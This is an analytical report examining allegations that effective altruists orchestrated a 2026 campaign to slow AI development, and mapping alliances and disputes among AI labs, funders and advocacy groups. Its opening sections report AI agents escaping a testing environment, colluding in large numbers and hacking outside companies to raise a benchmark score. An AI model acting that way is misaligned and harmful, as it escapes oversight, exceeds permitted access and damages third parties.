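On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had engineered that summer's public push to slow AI down. Wang (*INVESTIGATION*, 2026) described a "premeditated effort" that exploited an accident at OpenAI in July, an open letter by AI company employees a week later, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September. The Review is right that people with roots in the movement helped organise the letter. But several of the ties it lists are weak, one is probably wrong, and none shows that anyone had agreed on a plan before the accident.

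### From the accident to the resignation

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken out of a test. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the incidents about a week apart, and both paused some evaluations, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

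The Review writes that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents "colluded" to escape and break into other systems. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by people from Redwood Research and METR, who estimated that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files but about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Review's figure is about right for the number of agents that communicated but too high for the number that took part in the attack.

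Two bills followed on 23 July. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the accident in his press release. Later that day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced what the Review calls an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. The open letter came out on 28 July.

The campaign for a slowdown continued. In a 4 September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work.

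Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that by 14 September Dario Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow down, and other major developers had backed him.

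### The letter and its organisers

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because at present no company or country is in a position to slow down alone. It did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The Review therefore overstates the letter's request when it describes it as a call on the government to slow AI development.

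Some signers wanted a slowdown and others were much less sure, so if anyone scripted their comments, the script allowed for different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult.

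The Review also gives 1,300 as the number who signed on 28 July, but the letter appeared that day with 1,134 names. It had more than 1,200 the next day, according to Fortune (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The mistake is small, but the growth matters a little because some people signed only after seeing the letter in the news.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. The Review learned this from the letter itself, which acknowledged their "organizational support", so their role was never secret. They did coordinate in the ordinary sense of working together, as every open letter requires. But the Review has to show that they were carrying out a larger plan that also included the bills and Coxon's resignation.

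The letter's timing deserves more attention than the Review gives it. The organisers had 1,134 signatures from people at competing companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seven days after OpenAI's disclosure. That would be very fast for a letter begun on 21 July. The letter doesn't mention the accident. It is about the automation of AI research, which had worried many of the signers for some time. So the organisers had probably started earlier. If they had, the letter was indeed premeditated, but it wasn't a response to the accident, which only gave it a larger audience.

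OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the letter, so nobody has to look for hidden ties between it and the labs. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints OpenAI's statement that the world might at some point need to pace the rate of AI advancement.

### Page Hedley and Steven Adler

The Review's best-documented example of an effective altruist is Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders. He has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at the movement's San Francisco conference in 2016, and from 2024 to 2025 was a director at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close, long-standing ties to the movement. This is good evidence that Hedley is part of effective altruism, or was until very recently.

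The Review then adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund had closed more than a year before Hedley started at Longview, so the grant isn't evidence about him, though mentioning it links his name to Sam Bankman-Fried's. The Review also reports that Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The institute may well depend on Coefficient Giving, but that doesn't show whether Guidelight does, which would be more useful to know. The Review traced the careers and political donations of Guidelight's leaders but not its funders.

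Steven Adler, Guidelight's founder, is a much weaker case. The Review's political evidence is his 22 April donation to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political fund. Most of the fund's money comes from a nonprofit called Public First, which gets most of its own money from Anthropic. Adler and Anthropic therefore paid into the same fund, Adler directly and Anthropic through Public First, but Anthropic did not pay Adler. This is the projection problem again, with donors in place of grantees. The donation is decent evidence of Adler's politics but has no bearing on whether he is an effective altruist.

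His other tie is a past job at the Roots of Progress Institute, "founded by fellow effective altruist Jason Crawford". The Review gives no source for calling Crawford an effective altruist, and his own writing suggests he isn't one. Crawford is a leading figure in progress studies, a movement to understand technological and economic progress in order to increase it. In 2021 he posted "Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies" on the Effective Altruism Forum, where XR stands for existential risk. He was writing as an outsider from progress studies who wanted to know why effective altruists disagreed with his side.

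A job at Crawford's institute doesn't make Adler an effective altruist if Crawford isn't one. The job might even count slightly against the Review's theory, since people in progress studies tend to be more enthusiastic about new technology than people who campaign for a slowdown.

Hedley and Adler were also able to organise a letter by lab employees for the simpler reason that both used to work at OpenAI, Hedley as a policy and ethics adviser and Adler on safety. They knew people who could sign the letter and pass it on to colleagues, which makes their OpenAI careers a more relevant tie here than a conference talk from 2016.

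### Encode and the two congressmen

The Review bases its case about Encode on the group's donors, who include Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. That is a real tie to a central funder in the field, but a list of donors doesn't show how much of the budget each provides. Encode also began with a clear AI ethics issue, bias in criminal justice software. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, as a teenager, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms for scoring defendants' risk. Encode moved into AI safety later, so a mapmaker could file it under either field.

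A better tie is Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to an event notice that describes his work at Encode. He was also a central figure behind SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. This connects Encode to the state lawmakers' appeal of 4 September, as SB 53 is presumably one of their three laws. Anyone who suspects joint planning might first ask whether Encode's staff helped draft the appeal. Such help is a normal part of an advocacy group's work, but it would at least be a specific act by specific people.

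The Review links Lieu and Obernolte to the story through donations from Anthropic, which it says ranks second among contributors to Lieu's 2025–26 campaign and first among Obernolte's. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly. The rankings come from OpenSecrets, a research group that adds together donations from a company's political action committee and its employees. One person can give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so a handful of well-paid employees could put their employer near the top of a congressman's list. The money probably buys some goodwill, and voters should know about it. But Anthropic isn't the effective altruism movement, and the donations don't explain well who acted first in July.

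Lieu and Obernolte led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024. Obernolte asked for more money for the federal AI Safety Institute that year, and Lieu had been legislating on AI since at least 2023. If asked on 20 July which two members would respond first to a serious AI accident, a congressional reporter might well have named them. Anthropic's employees may have donated to the two congressmen because of their work on AI, in which case the congressmen's interest in AI explains both the donations and the bills.

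To distinguish between the explanations, the Review could have compared other members of Congress. If those who received donations from Anthropic's employees responded to the accident faster than equally interested colleagues who didn't, that would be some evidence that the donations mattered.

The same method would put the Stanford Review on the map of effective-altruist influence. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper in 1987 and later helped fund the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting AI. That connects the Review to Yudkowsky in two steps, and some of the chains the Review traces are about as long. Nobody would conclude from this connection that Yudkowsky shapes the newspaper's coverage.

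### Coxon's background

Ben Goertzel's essay of 15 September is only about Coxon. Goertzel calls him "a long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry with his opinions already formed and then timed his departure with the help of an EA network that knew how to handle the media.

The evidence about his earlier opinions is fairly good. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two EA funds. According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks nonprofits, he received $20,159 from Good Ventures in 2022 through a scholarship programme for people concerned with the long-term future. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip", because he thought records of individual recipients were no longer public. Private foundations generally have to list such grants on their tax returns,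 so Good Ventures' 2022 return should show whether the figure is correct.

If the scholarship is real, Coxon had probably taken an interest in AI risk before he trained a frontier model, so his resignation should be weaker evidence that the labs are reckless than a sceptic's would be. Suppose a researcher who already feared AI had a 60% chance of quitting in protest if the labs were reckless and a 40% chance if they were fairly careful. His resignation would multiply the odds that the labs are reckless by only 1.5. If a colleague who joined as a sceptic had chances of 10% and 1%, her resignation would multiply the odds by 10. Goertzel is right that the press described someone closer to the sceptic.

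But a prior belief doesn't make Coxon's account of the labs false. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him in public shortly before the company was due to sell shares. Coxon also reportedly gave up equity by leaving two months before it vested.

Goertzel's theory of infiltration is harder to believe. Coxon says he spent three years at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and moved to Anthropic only in the summer of 2026. (Fortune's headline for Huamani's report gave Coxon three years at Anthropic.) Someone who wanted to slow AI down would be setting back their own goal considerably by spending three years making the models better. 80,000 Hours has advised people to take jobs at the labs and change them from within, but that advice has reached a great many people, and they can follow it without instructions from anyone.

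Reports of how long Coxon was at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. Six weeks before 8 September was 28 July, the day of the letter and a week after OpenAI's disclosure. If he joined then, it is fair to ask what he expected to find. Four months would mean he joined in May, when he could not have known that an accident was coming.

Coxon gave TIME an interview but didn't answer the Associated Press. He told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, and to explain to the public what the next few years might look like. EA groups coach people in how to talk to journalists, and he may well have had help with the wording or with introductions to reporters. Such help would mean the resignation was better prepared than it appeared on the day, but it would connect the resignation to the letter or the bills only if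 the same people had worked on all three.

### What would show a plan

The Review makes two accusations in its opening paragraph. The first is that the effort was premeditated, and the second is that people linked to effective altruism "were able to instrumentalize" the accident, the letter and the resignation, meaning they used them for their own ends. The second is nearly certain and doesn't require premeditation. Campaigners who want AI regulated used an AI accident to argue for regulation, as road safety groups do after a crash. Political scientists use the term "policy windows" for the short periods when an event makes a neglected proposal possible, and competent advocates of every cause prepare for them.

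To show premeditation, the Review needed evidence of an agreement from before 21 July, such as a document dividing tasks among groups, or messages between Guidelight, Encode, the congressional offices and Coxon about what each would do and when.

As evidence on the bills and the letter, the Review offered past jobs, donations, forum accounts and lists of donors. These help establish who belongs to the movement. Even if all of them were correct, readers would know only that the people involved could have planned something together.

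The closest thing to a plan from before the accident was a public essay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that it called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that development might take a decade instead of a single year. Thomas Larsen, who spoke to Axios about the essay, had written the forecast AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, whose group Coxon admired. The proposal therefore came from people Coxon wanted to imitate, 12 days before OpenAI's disclosure and two months before his resignation. The Review could reasonably point to this connection. But the essay proposed what governments should do, its writers took it to a news organisation, and there is no sign that it assigned anyone a part in a publicity campaign. It was also far more ambitious than the letter of 28 July, whose signers asked only for tools. Groups working from one plan would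 more likely have asked for the same thing.

Two days is very little time to write legislation, so Lieu's office probably had a draft ready or adapted an old one. The Review describes Obernolte's bill as an amended version. Congressional staff routinely hold bills until a week when they will get attention. The speed of Lieu's bill would be evidence for the Review's theory only if someone found that Guidelight, Encode or their donors had supplied the text.

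### One accident and many reactions

The rival explanation is that OpenAI's accident frightened many people at once, and those who already feared AI acted first. If so, people outside the movement should have reacted too, and they did. Sam Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of AI acceleration, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own model training, and he later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Altman is an unlikely recruit to effective altruism, since a board with two members close to the movement dismissed him in 2023.

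The list of signers also counts against the claim. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed, as did Pachocki at OpenAI. Three months earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that political funds with backing from Meta and OpenAI were attacking the AI safety community as "doomers" whose rules would favour Anthropic. OpenAI also endorsed a letter that Encode had helped to organise, although it had subpoenaed Encode the year before, during the fight over OpenAI's restructuring. An effective altruist plot would have had to win over some of the movement's most determined opponents, or at least their senior scientists, while an alarming accident could have persuaded them without any coordination.

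This doesn't rule out a small group of planners at the centre. A few people may have arranged the first steps without directing what followed, and outsiders would then have joined in as they did. But the central group we know about is Guidelight and Encode, which put their names to what they organised.

Coxon resigned 49 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the timing is more plausible as a coincidence than it may seem. Both labs had already lost prominent staff over safety in recent years. If such resignations made the news four times a year at random, the chance of at least one in any given seven weeks would be 1 − e^(−4 × 49/365), or about 42%. The true chance was surely higher in August and September, because two labs had just announced that their models had broken out of tests, which gave worried employees a new reason to leave. The resignation therefore needs no special explanation.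 Its enormous audience might need one, though news of a young man saying publicly that his employer could kill everyone tends to spread on its own.

The plan also makes little sense from Anthropic's side. The Review counts donations from Anthropic as ties to the network. It also counts Coxon's resignation as a success for that network, even though Coxon resigned accusing Anthropic of endangering everyone. Anthropic might have welcomed the pressure for regulation, but it is harder to see why it would want that accusation just before a stock market listing.

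### The administration's campaign

Trump officials had taken up the idea of a conspiracy six weeks before the Review published its article. On 14 September President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that fears of AI taking over the world were "a hoax". *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that he also posted that week about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. An official Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House repeated it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. David Sacks had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI since 2025, as Fortune reported at the time.

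Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military into submission. The article doesn't date the quote, but it appears to come from February 2026, when Hegseth was in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models. The hostility was therefore older than the summer's events, and Hegseth was not replying to Coxon or to the letter.

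Fox News published Mizell (2026), *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, on 15 September, the same day as Goertzel's essay. It presented Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor whose money was behind "what critics call a coordinated AI doomerism campaign", and cited Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI. The figure is real, but it was a forecast. The report's summary attributes the charge of coordination to unnamed critics. A large budget is evidence that a funder could pay for a campaign, but it doesn't establish that the letter or the resignation was part of one.

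The administration also had a substantive argument, that slowing down would let China take the lead. This argument deserves a serious answer, and its merits don't depend on who proposed the slowdown. The letter's signers had seen the problem, so they asked for an international effort rather than for American companies to stop alone. Trump's suggestion that only China was happy is also hard to reconcile with the Washington Examiner's 2025 complaint that effective altruists supported chip export controls against China.

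A Politico poll published on 16 September found that 63% of Americans thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini took it as a sign that anti-AI feeling had grown since the officials' attacks began, but a single poll can't show a change. Many respondents had probably not heard the attacks, because the poll came out two days after Trump's remark to Huang. Coxon's posts the week before are a more likely influence, if there was one.

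Among both Trump voters and Harris voters, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, which makes the fear harder for officials to attack than one held only by the left. Another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite found that 60% of the electorate believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, belongs to the Tarbell Center, one of the organisations on Kevin Bass's diagram, and the article's headline calls Trump's position toxic. But the figures come from the pollsters, and they suggest that in mid-September most voters did not think the warnings were a trick.

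### Who amplified the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the publication Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) asked whether the attacks on effective altruism were themselves a coordinated campaign. Using AI tools, he searched X for particular keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and all rose sharply right afterwards.

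Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or organizations with an interest in the outcome. Johnston names the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and several political groups that oppose AI regulation. He concludes that the charge of running a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

That is about right, but Johnston's evidence has the same gap as the Review's. He documents that people with ties to one another made similar arguments after the same event, but we would expect the same if each of them had read Coxon's posts and been annoyed. To his credit, Johnston also reports that some of the heaviest posters, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left.

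He also chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his analysis can't show how common the attacks were on X as a whole, and his keywords will miss any critic who used different words. A fairer comparison would count how often the same accounts attack other opponents after other viral posts. If they always react this strongly, their reaction in September was not unusual. Near-identical wording within minutes, or the same unpublished link in several accounts at once, would be much better evidence of a shared plan than a rise in the number of attacks.

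Johnston isn't neutral either. He openly supports regulating AI and founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. Model Republic's website links to the nonprofit's accounts. Readers who discount the Stanford Review because of its politics have the same reason to discount Johnston somewhat.

Model Republic's later work comes closer to the evidence that an accusation of coordination requires. In November, its *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money, over more than a year, to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". They appear to have worked through a marketing company, Urban Legend. Most of their posts had no disclosure, but one was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group with links to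 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Model Republic also published the data so that others could check it.

One labelled advertisement is a small piece of evidence, but it documents an actual arrangement between a sponsor and a paid messenger, which neither the Review's list of old jobs nor Johnston's graphs do. For the other posts, Model Republic infers payment from a pattern and says "likely". The influencers also focused on chip sales to China for much of the year, so their work doesn't explain why so many accounts turned against effective altruism in the second week of September.

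## Signs of joint planning and of conflict among the mapped groups

The mapped labs, funders and nonprofits plan some things together, mainly grants and election spending. But they have split repeatedly over how strictly governments should regulate AI, often with organisations that share donors on opposite sides. In November 2026, the leaders of many of the nonprofits publicly called Anthropic unsafe. Most influence maps still treat all these groups as one actor.

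### SB 1047

The first big split came in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same operations threshold as in Biden's order.

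Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should be federal. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some from OpenAI, signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it.

Anthropic's position was in between. In July it said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it, for example by dropping a planned state agency and limiting the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. Wiener made many of the changes. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

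Anthropic had asked for changes that reduced the state's power over it. Commercial interest explains this more simply than a shared plan with the bill's sponsors, who wanted the stronger version. A year later they were on the same side, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's milder replacement, and Encode's Nathan Calvin helped pass it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

That alliance came under strain on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly given lawmakers a draft federal bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading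 its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on AI.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry". In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Hashim's article counts against Kevin Bass's theory, which implies that the job of its publisher, the Tarbell Center, is to protect Anthropic.

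Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft took its risk threshold from California law and that a court should apply a meaningful standard before the government halts a model. He compared this to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that even workplace safety law lets officials get an emergency order without first notifying the employer. Cimino also said that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

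Calvin then published nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct over the previous year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them with Amodei's reply. The complaints included the draft bill, Anthropic's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Calvin also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from that letter.

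Amodei thanked Calvin for his work and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. He defended the change to the pause commitment as necessary flexibility and treated the research spending as ordinary business. He also gave his own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict biological safeguards and early support for SB 53. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

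The exchange was polite, and both men may well want similar laws in the end. But if Anthropic and the advocacy groups had been lobbying to an agreed plan, the groups would presumably have objected before the draft bill reached Congress. Cimino said Anthropic had shown it to a small number of congressional offices, and the groups objected only after Politico published it. Three months earlier, Amodei had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Encode helped to organise, so working together on one request did not commit either side to supporting the other's next one.

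### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, and has weakened its safety pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

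The signers include leaders of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Tyler Johnston, who analysed the backlash against effective altruism, also signed, as did the TESCREAL critic Émile Torres and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". A map that linked every pair of signers would connect Torres to the head of Yudkowsky's institute.

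Geoffrey Irving is the most telling signer, because his new organisation, Resolution, had received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Bass estimated that Good Ventures held about $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares. A 1% fall in those shares would cost the foundation $77 million, nearly 15 times the $5.2 million that Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety by 2023. Grantees afraid of hurting the donor's investment would have had especially strong reason not to sign the day before the listing.

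The statement doesn't clear every grantee of that suspicion. The names on its website include nobody from METR or Redwood Research. Evaluators have a good reason to avoid slogans about companies they assess, but an organisation afraid of its funder would also stay silent. Not all the signers were disinterested, either. Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and one of xAI's co-founders also signed. Rivalry may explain a few signatures, but hardly those of the mathematicians and novelists on the list.

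People inside the movement also criticised Anthropic before the statement. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an EA Forum post, objects that investors have too much influence over Anthropic's governance and that its severance agreements contained hidden clauses against criticising the company.

### The Center for AI Policy

The year before, the funders themselves were on one side of a dispute. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for mandatory audits of frontier models and for a government office that could block models with inadequate audits. This was similar to the licensing that critics in 2023 believed Open Philanthropy's network wanted. Yet the center asked Open Philanthropy for money in 2025 and got none.

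Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote on the EA Forum that May that seven other donors had turned the center down, including Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. The center needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. Green-Lowe, who had been an effective altruist for 15 years, said none of the donors gave him a specific criticism. Some told him other grants looked more promising, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the center was a poor choice. The center later laid off most of its staff.

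Commenters on the post suggested two further explanations. One was that donors with money in AI companies prefer not to fund groups that would slow AI down. The commenter who raised this wasn't confident in it, and pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the center. The other was that coverage by Politico and others had made it riskier for prominent donors to support lobbying. If that is right, the early influence maps changed what the funders did, and a group that stated its aims openly lost out. The donors may also have been unimpressed by the center's work.

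Green-Lowe's account counts against the claim that the movement dominated Washington. He wrote that many congressional staff had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that in the spring of 2023 the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer Congress and no lobbying network. He was trying to raise money for lobbying, so he had a reason to say there was too little of it. But he also reported 406 meetings with congressional offices, which gave him a better view than most outsiders.

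The opposing sides in these four disputes had the following funders in common.

| Dispute | Opposing sides | Shared funders |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode against OpenAI, with Anthropic in between | Open Philanthropy had funded the center and OpenAI. Tallinn's fund has supported Encode, and he invested in Anthropic |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | The center against Open Philanthropy and other donors | None known. Tallinn had funded the center, while Moskovitz and Tuna funded Open Philanthropy |
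| Draft bill, October 2026 | Encode against Anthropic | Tallinn |
| Statement, November 2026 | The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and others against Anthropic | Moskovitz, Tallinn and, before 2023, Sam Bankman-Fried |

### What grantmakers plan together

Third parties' advice against the Center for AI Policy suggests that funders share opinions of applicants, and Hazell (2026) confirms that they do in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI policy team, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. They talk to colleagues at other funders about what each is working on and advise one another on decisions. Hazell was himself about to move to another funder, the Astralis Foundation.

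Hazell also writes that grantmakers sometimes bring grantees together to make quick progress on a question, such as "What are the top AI policy priorities for 2026?" This is some of the best public evidence for the mapmakers' suspicion of joint planning. If several groups agreed on a list at such a meeting and then lobbied for it, they would be coordinating in the full sense. But he doesn't describe what any meeting decided, and he says that many of the most impressive results he knows of are too sensitive to publish. So outsiders can't tell whether the meetings produce a plan or just a discussion.

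The movement's invitation-only summits, such as the Meta Coordination Forum, appear to have no public minutes, and shared offices such as Constellation make informal planning easy. But people who share an office can also disagree there, and nobody has presented a political plan that came out of either setting.

Funders also refer grant opportunities to one another. Luke Muehlhauser wrote on the EA Forum that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy therefore recommended such work to other donors. This is plainly coordination, because staff who knew that one donor would refuse looked for another. It also complicates the charge that the network is a left-wing operation, since Muehlhauser said his team had spent years looking for conservative groups to support and had found few that it thought good enough.

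In the same thread Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that by Muehlhauser's own account the other donors rejected most of the grants he referred to them. Those donors evidently made their own decisions. Habryka also guessed that Open Philanthropy could tolerate criticism of itself much better than Good Ventures could tolerate criticism of Moskovitz. Muehlhauser posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the frontier labs, in reply to people who doubted this was common. A colleague had picked the examples, and two were by journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The examples show that such criticism happens, but not how often people hold back.

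### Public First and the 2026 elections

The clearest case of a lab paying for political work is Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First, announced in February 2026. Public First is an advocacy group led by former members of Congress from both parties. It passes money to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Hashim and Irwin reported in October that Public First had just given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. A second committee, Guardrails Alliance, had announced $1.65 million in new donations and spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future, the fund that opposes AI regulation. A third, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Donors on the safety side included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

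These committees were clearly pursuing the same goal, and they may have divided the work between them. Federal law lets super PACs plan with one another, so any agreement would have been legal. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but not their conversations. Public First, as a nonprofit, doesn't have to name its donors, and the public knows about the $20 million because Anthropic announced it. If the filings show that the committees rarely spent on the same race, they were probably dividing up the races, though each could also have read the others' filings and avoided their races.

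Anthropic's donation helped politicians who want AI regulated, including some who want stricter regulation than Anthropic does. Public First had supported Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat in a congressional primary. Bores lost, and in October he was among the critics of Anthropic's draft bill. Wiener had written the 2024 bill that Anthropic first declined to support.

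### OpenAI's subpoenas

Unlike journalists, OpenAI could legally demand documents from its critics in 2025. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure, and OpenAI suspected that he or another competitor was behind the groups opposing the change. It served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. In the subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI asked for information about donors and for all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

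Encode and The Midas Project, Johnston's group, said the demands went well beyond the lawsuit. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI wanted Encode's private communications about SB 53 and The Midas Project's communications with journalists. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of evading the question of "who is really funding them". Calvin said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this".

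Kwon had a point about Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to halt the restructuring. The court accepted the brief, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post about a later brief that the court refused. But anyone who thought OpenAI should remain a nonprofit had reason to file such a brief, and Encode denied any contact with Musk. The other six groups had no part in the lawsuit. Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation denied receiving money from Musk. Some of the groups also said the subpoenas had harmed them, for example by making it difficult to get insurance.

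OpenAI does not appear to have published anything from the subpoenas that shows Musk funding or directing these groups, and no court is known to have found that he did. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict concerned his claims against OpenAI and did not settle whether he had funded or directed the nonprofits.

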